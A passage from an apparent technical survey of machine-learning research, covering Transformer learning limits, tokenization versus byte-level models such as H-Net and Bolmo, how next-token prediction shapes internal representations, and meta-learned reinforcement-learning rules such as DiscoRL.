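Another result shows how much depends on choices outside the layers themselves. Transformers had to read a list of connections in a graph and say whether a particular one was present, and they failed when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not. The same architecture learned the task at every size but one, where it narrowly missed the 90 per cent mark. Because they changed two things at once, the labels may not explain all of the improvement, but the architecture was clearly not the obstacle.

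Position encodings tell a Transformer where each token stands. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine, and none worked for every task. For checking brackets nested to any depth, the standard rotary encoding failed on longer strings even when the network had trained on strings of that length. With no position encoding, only one of five runs trained on strings of up to 32 bracket pairs could handle 256 pairs.

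### Whether one architecture can suit every task

Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks favour different position encodings. If the same is true of other parts of the architecture, any single architecture would be a compromise. To investigate this, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, let training redesign a small part of the Transformer for each task, then tested each new design on the other tasks.

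They replaced its fixed nonlinear functions with adjustable join-the-dots curves. The process had two stages:

1. Train several copies of the network at once, with separate weights but a shared set of curves. The weights learn from one part of the data and the curves from another, which keeps the curves from fitting one particular set of weights.
2. Freeze the curves, discard the weights and train a new network from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

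On small algorithmic tasks, the new designs were much better than the standard Transformer. They trained two to three times as fast on four-digit addition and nested arithmetic. On some tasks, the standard Transformer succeeded or failed depending on its random starting weights, while the new designs trained reliably.

But the designs rarely suited other tasks, and many did worse on them than the standard Transformer. One exception was a design for addition that also helped with addition in which the digits are reversed.

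The gains on children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code were small, though larger on code than on prose, and they carried over well from one dataset to another. Most of the gain came from the feed-forward layers. Softmax, the standard way of turning attention scores into weights, was hard to improve on.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard Transformer is close to a good design for language but a poor one for algorithms. They acknowledge that their networks were tiny, that they changed only a few functions, and that the differences may disappear with more data. They did not optimize one design for several tasks at once, so they leave open whether the conflict between tasks is unavoidable.

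The finding fits poorly with Merrill and colleagues' expressivity thesis, under which the optimizer chooses among solutions. Standard Transformers can already express all of these small tasks at the lengths involved, so the new curves mainly changed which solutions training finds and how fast. Expressive power and inductive bias are separate properties, and a designer can improve one without improving the other.

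A self-improving system that redesigned its architecture after each task would probably specialise, much as AM's heuristics worked well for sets and poorly for numbers. It would need a broad mixture of tasks to avoid this, and somebody would have to choose the mixture.

### What intermediate tokens change

So far, the networks have answered in a single pass. The theorems on chain of thought show that a Transformer can compute much more if it writes out intermediate steps. In the shell game, for example, these steps are the last column of the table of swaps (3, 5, 2, 4). Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough however long the game lasts.

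The same approach helps with parity, where the difficulty is in learning. For the string 1011, a model can write the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new digit depends only on the previous digit and the next bit of the string, so no step depends on dozens of inputs at once.

Tokens add depth only when they carry results, which the network computes in one pass and reads in the next. Blank padding tokens instead give a network more room to compute in parallel without adding weights. With enough padding, a fixed-depth Transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so it still cannot play long shell games if the conjecture holds. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid with padding can solve every problem in NC1, including working out whether a long logical formula is true.

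Writing out intermediate results helps a purely recurrent network much less. The network can access those results later only through the same fixed-size state, so its limit on recall remains.

| Limit | Kind | Effect of written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Long shell games, for a fixed Transformer | Expressive, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Removed, at about one token per swap |
| Recall from long lists, for a recurrent network | Expressive, proved | Remains |
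| Parity of short strings, for a small Transformer | Learning | Eased, if the model learns to write the steps |
| Finding a listed connection from final answers only | Learning | Not tested on small networks; more detailed labels helped |
| Extra training text that a Transformer needs compared with a hybrid | Cost | None on the text needed to reach the same loss |

Altabaa and colleagues' tests of five language models from several companies give some idea of how much written steps help in practice. With reasoning turned off, even the best model could reliably do little more than detect whether something was present in a list. None could handle majority voting at 128 bits, which a small Transformer trained for the purpose had learned. When allowed to reason before answering, one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, solved most of the tasks at that length, including parity. It still failed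 on brackets, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks, in some cases because it ran out of tokens.

GPT-5 was trained on a vast amount of text in which people count, keep tallies and work through problems in steps. Its success shows that a Transformer can use such procedures to overcome limits on both what it can express and what it can learn, but it is much weaker evidence that a Transformer would invent the running tally if nobody had ever written one down.

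## Whether a model can learn its own units of text

The running tally that lets a Transformer compute parity works only if each bit has its own token. If the tokenizer turned 1011 into a single token, the network would receive one number instead of four separate bits to tally. Developers usually choose a procedure for building the vocabulary rather than choosing each token by hand. Most often they use byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent units.

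### Three merges

Suppose the whole training text is "seven seven eleven oven ten". Byte-pair encoding starts from single letters, counts every neighbouring pair within a word, joins the most common pair into a new unit, and counts again.

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | Words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | s-e-v-e-n (twice), e-l-e-v-e-n, o-v-e-n, t-e-n |
| 1 | e + n | 5 | s-e-v-en (twice), e-l-e-v-en, o-v-en, t-en |
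| 2 | v + en | 4 | s-e-ven (twice), e-l-e-ven, o-ven, t-en |
| 3 | e + ven | 3 | s-even (twice), e-l-even, o-ven, t-en |

Three merges shorten the text from 23 units to 11. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from single letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, as *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) describes. With these three merges, "seventeen" becomes s, even, t, e, en. Software normally splits the text at spaces first, so no merge can join parts of two words.

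Real vocabularies come from far more text and usually hold between 30,000 and 300,000 tokens, but the merges still depend only on frequency. In the example, they put "even" inside "seven" and split "seventeen" into pieces that include neither "seven" nor "teen".

### What the units hide

The network receives the token "even" only as a number, say 9, which it uses to look up a list of weights. It can't tell from that number alone that the token has four letters or that two of them are e. To count the e's in "eleven", which is split into the tokens e, l, and even, the network must have learned that the third token contains two.

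Digits cause a similar problem. If a tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three from the left, 1234 + 567 becomes 123, 4 and 567. The 4 and the 7 are both ones digits, but the 4 is its own token and the 7 is the last digit of 567. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, so the network can add 234 and 567 directly to get 801.

Tokenization loses no information, because joining the tokens restores the text exactly. A table with the count of each letter in each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would have about 3.3 million entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in such a model. Weights that encode these counts therefore exist, and the limits are learning and compute. The network has to learn the spelling of each token from scattered evidence in its training text, such as typing errors, rhymes and dictionary entries.

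### How much it matters

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained some networks to read tokens and others to read bytes. Bytes are the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, and an English letter takes one byte. On CUTE, a test of spelling and tasks such as swapping letters, the token networks scored 70 per cent at 200 million weights and 81 per cent at 3 billion. The byte networks scored over 99 per cent at every size. The token networks improved steadily with size, as one would expect if more resources could overcome their limitation.

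Access to letters is not always enough. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, tested three earlier byte models of roughly seven billion weights or more, which scored between 51 and 54 on CUTE. Olmo 3, a token model, scored 57. The researchers suggest that Olmo 3 had probably trained on much more text, which made up for not seeing letters directly. Their own byte model, Bolmo, scored 79, but its training data included 75 million tokens of synthetic spelling exercises. Olmo 3 still did worse after further training on the same mixture, so the exercises don't explain the whole difference. A byte network of 200 million weights scored 99, while much larger ones scored about 50. This gap is harder to explain, but the training or testing conditions probably differed in some important way.

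Reading bytes has not obviously improved performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Bolmo scored 68.0 and Olmo 3 scored 73.1. On harder competition-style problems, Bolmo scored 29.8 and Olmo 3 scored 37.5. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's shortfall to the extra training in general, not to the switch to bytes. Word problems also test much more than how well a model handles digits, so these scores are weak evidence about whether digit tokens harm addition.

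The clearest effect on languages is on the number of tokens a text takes. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokenizer of the Qwen3 models with one fitted to a mixture of English, German, code and mathematics. On a set of science questions in English, both tokenizers averaged 4.92 bytes per token. On the German version, the Qwen tokenizer averaged 3.58 and the fitted one 4.93, so the German questions take about 38 per cent more tokens with the Qwen tokenizer. The network with the fitted tokenizer was slightly more accurate on the German science questions but much less accurate on a German test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

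### Reading bytes directly

The obvious remedy is to drop the vocabulary and train an ordinary Transformer on bytes, as ByT5 did in 2022. But a token covers about four bytes, so a byte model has four times as many positions, and full attention, which compares every pair of positions, needs sixteen times as much computation.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) measured the penalty for using bytes instead of tokens. Given the same text and the same computation per byte, a token Transformer averaged 53.3 per cent on seven tests of language and common sense, while a byte Transformer averaged 44.1 per cent. Giving the byte Transformer more than twice the computation raised its score only to 44.3 per cent.

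Wang and colleagues improved the method in two ways. For the first 30 per cent of training, they averaged the input vectors of every four bytes and had the network predict the next four as a group, so that it could process more text. They also gave it extra vectors for common short strings of bytes. These networks reached a lower loss than token networks with the same number of weights but a higher loss than token networks trained with the same amount of computing. When Wang and colleagues ran each token network's layers four times, most of the byte networks' advantage over token networks of the same size disappeared. That advantage therefore seems to come mostly from doing more computation with each weight.

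Most other designs group the bytes inside the network. A small encoder reads every byte, a large main network processes the groups, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in how they place the boundaries between groups.

The Byte Latent Transformer uses a separate small model to predict each next byte, and starts a new group of bytes where the prediction is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, over the possible next bytes. After "seve", the small model might give "n" a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01, for an entropy of about 0.08 bits. After "seven" and a space, sixteen continuations might be equally likely, for an entropy of 4 bits, so a new group would start there. The main network therefore does more computation where the text is hard to predict. But the small model's estimates of difficulty are fixed before the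 main network starts training, much like a tokenizer's vocabulary.

### Dynamic chunking

Hwang and colleagues' design, H-Net, learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. It processes text in five steps:

1. The encoder reads the bytes from left to right and produces a vector xₜ for each position t. The vector also reflects the bytes before it.
2. A routing module compares each vector with the one before it and computes a boundary score, pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(W_q xₜ, W_k xₜ₋₁)). W_q and W_k are learned tables of weights, and the cosine is 1 when the two results point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of −0.6 gives 0.8. H-Net places a boundary wherever the score is at least 0.5.
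3. H-Net keeps the vectors at the boundaries, discards the others and passes the shortened sequence to the main network, which holds most of the weights.
4. A smoothing step blends each output z of the main network with the previous blended one, z̄ₜ = Pₜ zₜ + (1 − Pₜ) z̄ₜ₋₁, where Pₜ is the score of that chunk's boundary.
5. H-Net repeats each blended vector for every byte until the next boundary, adds back the encoder's detailed vectors, and has the decoder predict the next byte.

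The smoothing step makes the boundaries learnable. A yes-or-no decision has no slope, because raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change it. Smoothing instead uses the score to blend the new output with the previous blended one. If the new output is 10, the previous blended one is 4 and the score is 0.5, the blend is 7, and raising the score by 0.01 raises the blend by 0.06. The gradient can therefore show whether a more confident boundary would lower the loss. H-Net also multiplies the result by a confidence value that equals exactly 1 in the calculation but still passes a gradient back.

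Left to itself, the network might put a boundary at almost every byte, which saves no computing, or at hardly any. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty

N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1) F G + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

where N is the target number of bytes per chunk, F is the fraction of positions with a boundary and G is the average score. When F and G are equal and N is 6, the penalty is 1 for a boundary every six bytes, 1.2 for no boundaries and 6 for a boundary at every byte. They multiply it by 0.03 before adding it to the prediction loss, so the target is only a soft one. With a target of 6, the network settled at 4.8 bytes per chunk.

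The main network can itself be an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger chunks. The table compares networks that used the same text and almost the same amount of computation per byte. "Bits per byte" is the prediction loss per byte in base-2 logarithms, so lower is better.

| Network | Where it cuts the text | Bits per byte | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Transformer | GPT-2's tokenizer | 0.756 | 53.3 |
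| Byte Transformer | Nowhere | 0.859 | 44.1 |
| H-Net | Every six bytes | 0.780 | 51.6 |
| H-Net | At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 | 53.4 |
| H-Net, one level | Learned boundaries | 0.755 | 53.6 |
| H-Net, two levels | Learned boundaries | 0.743 | 55.5 |

On English, one level of learned boundaries did no better than the simple rule of cutting at spaces. Hwang and colleagues found that the learned boundaries fell mostly at spaces, so the network had learned much the same rule. The gain came from adding a second level. The two-level H-Net, with 870 million weights, matched the average accuracy of a token Transformer that had 1.3 billion weights and used 60 per cent more computing per byte.

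Learned boundaries helped more in text that does not put spaces between words. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the token Transformer scored 59.9 per cent, H-Net with the spaces rule 62.9, and H-Net with learned boundaries 66.3. On code, both H-Nets beat the token Transformer by a similar margin.

The most quoted figure is for DNA, where H-Net needed about 3.6 times less human genome data than ordinary networks to reach the same loss. Those networks read one base at a time, without a tokenizer, so the result shows that grouping bases helps, but not that learned groups beat a fixed vocabulary. H-Net also had about twice as many weights (64 million against 29 million).

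Bits per byte favors some tokenizers before any training, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained network that gives all 256 byte values equal probability scores 8 bits per byte. An untrained network that does the same with GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which average about 4.6 bytes each, scores about 3.4. This puts H-Net at a disadvantage, though a smaller bias favors it: Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual formula overstates a token model's loss because it counts only one way of cutting the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 tokenizers on otherwise similar networks and found at most a weak link between bits per byte and test scores. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence for H-Net than the loss.

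Hwang and colleagues tested no model larger than the equivalent of a 1.3-billion-weight Transformer, and training with their code took up to twice as long as training an ordinary network. In October 2026, Cartesia, a voice-AI company that employs some of the H-Net team, reported in *From Tokens to Bytes I* that a newer generation of H-Nets matches an open-source Transformer with 3 billion weights while using a tenth of the computing and data. Since the comparison is with a released model, some of the saving may come from better data or tuning.

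### Do the boundaries mark meaningful units?

H-Net's boundaries often look sensible. The two-level version sometimes put "such as" into a single chunk, and it often still cut between words when Hwang and colleagues deleted the spaces. But in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, by Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), their one-level H-Net cut "checking" after "ch" and broke "model" into three.

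Persian is a stricter test because its words often combine a stem with several endings, and linguists can mark where the parts join. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, marked these boundaries by hand in 2,000 sentences and compared the models' boundaries with them using F1, which falls with both missed and spurious boundaries. H-Net scored 68.4 and their extended version, H-Net++, scored 73.8, against 31.2 for a network that cut the text at fixed intervals. H-Net++ also averaged 76.6 on Persian language tasks, compared with 71.2 for a token model half its size.

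Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say in their summary that H-Net++ learned its units without explicit supervision, but its loss includes a term that rewards agreement with a rule-based analyser of Persian words. H-Net++ also has a special input for an invisible character that separates the parts of Persian words. Removing the analyser term lowered the task average by only half a point, so the network didn't depend on it heavily. Plain H-Net's score of 68.4 is still cleaner evidence that prediction alone leads a network towards the parts of words. The learned units are also specific to their training text. When they applied the Persian network to Turkish, which builds words quite differently, the boundary score fell to 38.9.

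Neitemeier and colleagues asked instead whether the boundaries fall where they could save the most work. They divided the average loss at the start of a chunk by the average loss over all bytes. A ratio of 1 means that the start of a chunk is no harder to predict than the average byte. Starting a new chunk every five bytes gave a ratio of 1.00, and H-Net gave only 1.19.

Their own design, SOMBRERO, raised the ratio to 3.0. It smooths over individual bytes instead of whole chunks, and it adds a small loss, (1 − P − p)², where P is the probability the network gave the actual next byte and p is the boundary score. This loss pushes the score up wherever the network predicts badly. SOMBRERO lowered the prediction loss from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte, and nearly all of that improvement came from the change in smoothing.

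At 2.2 billion weights, the advantage disappeared, and H-Net and SOMBRERO had nearly identical losses (0.6126 and 0.6128). H-Net's ratio rose to 2.0 without any help, while SOMBRERO's stayed at 3.1. Neitemeier and colleagues suspect that exact boundary positions matter less when the encoders and decoders are stronger. Both designs had higher average accuracy than token networks that used the same amount of computing.

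Useful units can also form in a network that has no chunking module. Wang and colleagues had a plain byte network copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated near the ends of words, and the network kept attending to the same few positions for several letters in a row. The researchers then made 7 of the 28 layers work on averages over groups of about four bytes, without retraining, and performance hardly changed. The same change badly hurt a token network's performance in nearly all its layers. Another small byte model chose the groups, so the experiment shows that some later layers no longer needed individual letters, but not exactly which units the network had formed.

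### Converting a trained token model

A byte model trained from scratch has to compete with token models whose data and methods improve every few months. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted Olmo 3, a token model, into a byte model. They kept its Transformer layers and added an encoder, a boundary predictor and a decoder. They first froze the old layers and trained the new parts to reproduce the token model's behaviour. Then they trained everything together on about 39 billion tokens' worth of text, less than one per cent of the amount typically used for training.

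Bolmo's boundary predictor learned to copy the original tokenizer's boundaries, and matched them at more than 99 per cent of positions. It had to look one byte ahead to do so, because tokenizers also look ahead. For example, they cut after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, also found that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from the original ones. The conversion gives the network access to the letters but keeps the old units. The boundaries can change afterwards, and Minixhofer and colleagues trained versions with longer chunks, which ran faster but were somewhat less accurate.

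The study has since appeared in *Nature* and also covers conversions of Qwen3 and Llama 3. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* (何, 2026), the converted models kept nearly all of their general ability but were slightly less likely to write working code on the first attempt. The largest had about eight billion weights.

A token model can also train a separate byte model by passing on its probabilities. If the token model gives "even" a probability of 0.5, "eleven" 0.2 and "ten" 0.3, then the next byte is "e" with probability 0.7 and "t" with probability 0.3. henry (2026), in *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了*, describes work at Meta and the University of Washington that used Llama 3 to train byte models this way. From fitted scaling curves, the researchers predicted that byte students would eventually reach an average accuracy four points higher than token students could.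 If they are right, tokens limit the accuracy a model can reach, and extra computing would not close the gap. Nobody has yet trained students large enough to check this projection.

### What people still choose

To apply the removal test here, we can change each remaining choice and see whether the network learns different units. Hwang et al. and Neitemeier et al. have already made several of these changes.

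| What people set | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | One or two | With two, the first level also cut after the first few letters of a word |
| Target chunk length | 4, 5, 6 or 7 bytes | Chunk length followed the target closely |
| Type of layer in the encoder | Recurrent or Transformer | Transformer layers gave a much higher loss and less compression |
| Kind of text, with the same settings | English, Chinese or code | Chunks averaged 6.9, 5.8 and 7.2 bytes |
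| Base alphabet for text | Nothing | Unknown |

By this test, H-Net moves the choice of units into its settings, since several of them affect the boundaries it finds. But a few settings constrain a network much less than a list of 50,000 strings. The same settings also worked for English, Chinese and code. Hwang and colleagues had to give the token Transformer a different tokenizer because GPT-2's cut Chinese and code into too many pieces.

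Efforts to automate the target have so far mostly replaced it with other hand-set numbers. In May 2026, Dang and colleagues raised the target during training from 5.0 to 6.5 bytes, and by a further 5 per cent if the loss fell below a threshold. At 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy rose from 51.1 to 51.7. Their method replaced one hand-set number with six: the starting and final targets, the length of the warm-up, the threshold, the size of the boost and the period over which to average the loss.

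The base alphabet may matter most for the languages that tokenizers already handle badly. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. Minixhofer and colleagues write that in a byte model UTF-8 "is the tokenizer". Haltiuk, who works on Ukrainian models, thinks that grouping bytes confines much of the extra computation to the small encoder, but considers it an open question which common alphabet language models should use.

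Learned chunks do remove one restriction of a fixed vocabulary. H-Net computes a chunk's vector from its bytes, so a newly coined word can become a single unit without anyone adding it to a list. This is a small step towards what Cao and Yang want from a system that extends its own vocabulary. The new unit is still only a stretch of text, though, and the network has to learn its meaning in the usual way.

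As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a widely used model that has dropped its tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote a year earlier that all leading language models still relied on tokens. LMU Munich's October announcement of the *Nature* study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that byte models are not yet a viable alternative in practice, and notes that the model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". Developers are also still investing in tokenizers. In September, *tokenizers v1* (Zucker, 2026) reported measurements of a new version of Hugging Face's widely used tokenizer software and explained that tokenization can become the bottleneck as models get faster.

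## How the objective shapes concepts, and whether objectives can be learned

A model that reads bytes has access to every letter, but it forms a concept of "word" or "number" only if its training objective leads it to. For most of a language model's training, the objective is to predict the next token, and critics doubt that this produces well-organised concepts. Some researchers have added learned terms to human-written objectives, and others have trained a network to learn the whole objective.

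### What next-token prediction rewards

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. Statisticians call this quantity cross-entropy. Suppose that in the training text "The coin landed on" continues with "heads" 70 per cent of the time and "tails" 30 per cent. If the network always gives "heads" a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

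−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This comes to 0.693 for p = 0.5, 0.611 for p = 0.7 and 0.765 for p = 0.9. The minimum is at 0.7, so the loss rewards matching the frequencies in the text, including the frequency of mistakes. If one text in twenty contains the wrong answer to a sum and nothing earlier in the text signals the error, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 5 per cent.

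A concept can lower the loss further. Suppose that 40 per cent of these texts mention earlier that the coin has two heads, and that the other 60 per cent split evenly between heads and tails. A network that can distinguish the two kinds of text has an average loss of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.693, or 0.416. Recognising a two-headed coin therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.195 per appearance of the sentence, so training favours forming the concept.

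The loss depends only on the probabilities a network gives, so a network with a general concept of a two-headed coin has the same loss as a network that has memorised forty ways of describing such a coin, if both give the same probabilities. Networks usually compute a probability p from a score z. If there are two outcomes and p is the probability given to one that occurs 70% of the time, the slope of the average loss with respect to z is p − 0.7. This slope is zero at p = 0.7, so the loss then doesn't push the network toward a simpler way of computing its answer.

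### Does better prediction bring better concepts?

Cao and Yang object that next-token prediction does not reward concepts whose value appears much later. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training splits one concept into several mechanisms and lets unrelated mechanisms interfere with each other. They call the result a "fractured entangled representation".

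Kumar and colleagues' simplest example is GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get nine in all three trials, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten every time. The researchers suggest that this happens because a model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic before the model has learned a general method for it, so the model develops separate tricks for calculus.

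The usual reply is that better prediction eventually forces a model to find the general method, because separate tricks use up weights and fail on new cases. GPT-4, the next generation, got the animal question right every time. Kumar and colleagues accept this but point out that one can't tell from correct answers whether the tricks merged into one method or multiplied until they covered every case. They also expect fracture to be worst at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from.

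Researchers trained a Transformer only to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity encoded the position of the pieces. Later analysts found that it worked out the position with many local rules, such as one that applied only when B4 and C4 were occupied and someone had just played on A4. Training on prediction seems to have led the network to represent the board but not to learn the short general rule for flipping pieces.

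*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a more hopeful argument. Suppose a text depends on five independent hidden facts, each with three possible values. A network that tracks every combination needs 3⁵ = 243 probabilities. A network that tracks each fact separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, which determine all 243 exactly. The paper claims that Transformers learn this compact form. Both forms give the same predictions and therefore the same loss, so something else, such as a preference for compact solutions, must favour the smaller one. The argument also depends on the facts being independent, which subjects like arithmetic and calculus are not.

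### Two networks that draw the same skull

It is hard to check how a large model organises everything it knows, so Kumar and colleagues used networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture by computing every pixel's hue, saturation and brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that generated them, occasionally adding neurons or connections. The process had no fixed target. The ancestors of one picture, a skull, became symmetrical early on and then face-like, long before anyone could have recognised a skull.

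Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull image. After 100,000 steps, its output looked identical to the original.

To compare the insides of the two networks, they first mapped each neuron's output at every pixel. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the maps were irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

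They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the copy just distorted it. Because both tests could miss a well-organised feature spread over several neurons, they also looked at combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, and the difference remained. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, where one weight in the evolved network swings the apple's stem from side to side.

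These tests of single weights measure something close to the hit rate, which Lenat attributed to LISP in AM's case. Here both networks have the same architecture, and so the same notation, yet small edits work well in one and badly in the other. The architecture can represent the tidy solution, because the evolved weights fit it exactly. Gradient descent on the image did not find that solution, so the failure to capture symmetry is a learning limit, even though the network reproduced the image perfectly.

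The evidence is still thin because the networks are tiny, there are only three pictures, and the comparison rests mostly on looking at images. Training on a single skull also does little to push a network to treat symmetry as a rule, whereas training on thousands of different skulls might. Kumar and colleagues proposed that experiment but did not run it.

The two networks differ in more than their objective. One grew gradually by evolution, guided by people who like symmetry, while the other had a fixed size and was trained with gradients. In an older experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, and it produced networks with significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target is at least partly responsible for the difference.

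### What the hidden difference affects

If two networks give identical outputs, their insides matter only when something changes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when training continues on only part of the input. Their simplest task was the function y = |x|, which a network can compute as

y = k (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

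with k = 1. Changing k to 1.1 steepens both halves at once. Lehman and Stanley trained networks on positive x only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this many times. They measured the error on negative x, which the networks never saw during this stage. Hand-built networks that captured the symmetry kept the left half much better than networks trained from scratch, and evolved image networks had a similar advantage. If the new slope was too far from the old one, however, gradient descent broke the tidy structure as well.

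The test detects interference better than it detects a unified concept. A network with one weight for the right half and an unrelated weight for the left has no concept of symmetry, but it would pass perfectly because training on the right would never change the weight for the left.

Lehman and Stanley also found that new networks forgot less when the loss trained them to copy the internal activity of a well-organised network. An objective can therefore reward good internal structure directly, if a network with that structure is already available.

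### Adding a learned term to the loss

In November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, proposed a method that needs no such example. Stanley and Lehman are among its authors. They train a second network, an autoencoder, which squeezes the main network's internal activity through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. The main network then minimises

L = L_task + λ × (mean squared error of the rebuilding)

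where λ sets the strength of the new term. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so this favours regular internals. Sheppard and colleagues rescale each neuron's activity first, because otherwise the main network could reduce the error just by making its activity smaller. They also train the autoencoder only on the parts it already rebuilds best. If it adapted to the irregular parts, the pressure to fix them would disappear.

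On the butterfly, the method gave more symmetrical neuron maps, though not from every random starting point. The clearer test was division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 hours. Small Transformers tend to "grok" such problems, meaning they fit the training examples quickly but solve new ones only much later. This delay fits the earlier point about the slope, since a network that already fits its examples gets almost no guidance from the loss. Researchers usually shorten the delay by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

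The table gives the median number of training steps before the network solved 99 per cent of the problems it had not trained on. All runs used weight decay. The extra term applied to the attention weights.

| Extra term in the loss | Whole layer, one problem at a time | One connection, across problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Autoencoder with fixed random weights | 33,000 | 1 run in 8 succeeded |
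| Autoencoder trained on everything | 41,000 | 38,000 |
| Autoencoder trained on the most regular parts | 13,000 | 8,000 |

Much of the gain in the first column comes from the hand-designed narrow middle layer, since even a random autoencoder cut the time by two thirds. Learning what counts as regular produced the rest. The step counts leave out the training of the second network. The faster version needs a separate slot for every possible problem, which would be impractical for ordinary language.

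People also chose to encourage internals that are easy to compress. Kumar and colleagues had warned that a compact network can be poorly organised. For example, the most compact network that generates a single image of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, which would be a problem if someone later wanted to open the mouth.

### DiscoRL: a network that sets the targets

In reinforcement learning, researchers have gone further and let a network define nearly the whole loss. DQN's loss is based on the assumption that an agent should predict its total future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) asked whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas. Its agents output a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and a learned rule determined how to use them.

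DiscoRL, from a Google DeepMind team, is a much larger successor. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a "meta-network" that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It gives out targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. In simplified form, the two steps are

θ′ = θ − η ∇_θ d(y_φ, f_θ)

φ ← φ + μ ∇_φ R(θ′)

The agent has weights θ and outputs f_θ, and the meta-network has weights φ and supplies the targets y_φ. The agent's loss is the distance d between its outputs and the targets, and η and μ are step sizes. R(θ′) is the agent's reward after the update. The second line traces the effect of the targets on that reward back through the agent's learning, and changes the meta-network so that its next targets lead to higher reward. The meta-network starts random, so the first agents learn almost nothing.

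Oh and colleagues trained a population of agents on 57 Atari games, with one meta-network shared among them. They froze the resulting rule, Disco57, and used it to train new agents on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the training set gave Disco103, which they tested on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks the learned rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms, including on games with different controls and visual input. Rules trained on more games, and on more varied ones, performed better.

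Some of DiscoRL's predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, but after training they carried information about large rewards coming soon and about how undecided the agent would be over its future actions. These predictions also seem to matter for performance, at least on harder tasks. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested the rule without its auxiliary part on a simple game called Catch. On an 8 × 8 grid the final score hardly changed, but on a 16 × 16 grid it fell by about 0.76 on a normalised scale, even when the game's rules stayed the same throughout.

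### Replacing the games

DiscoRL still depended on human-made games, which define what counts as a reward. In November 2026, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced them with games produced by random neural networks. Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and 128 steps. A random network u computes where the chosen action pushes the state, and the state moves part of the way there:

s′ = (1 − α) s + α u(s, a)

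Some games add random noise. Half the reward depends on matching the action a second random network would have chosen, and the other half on how a third random network scores the new state.

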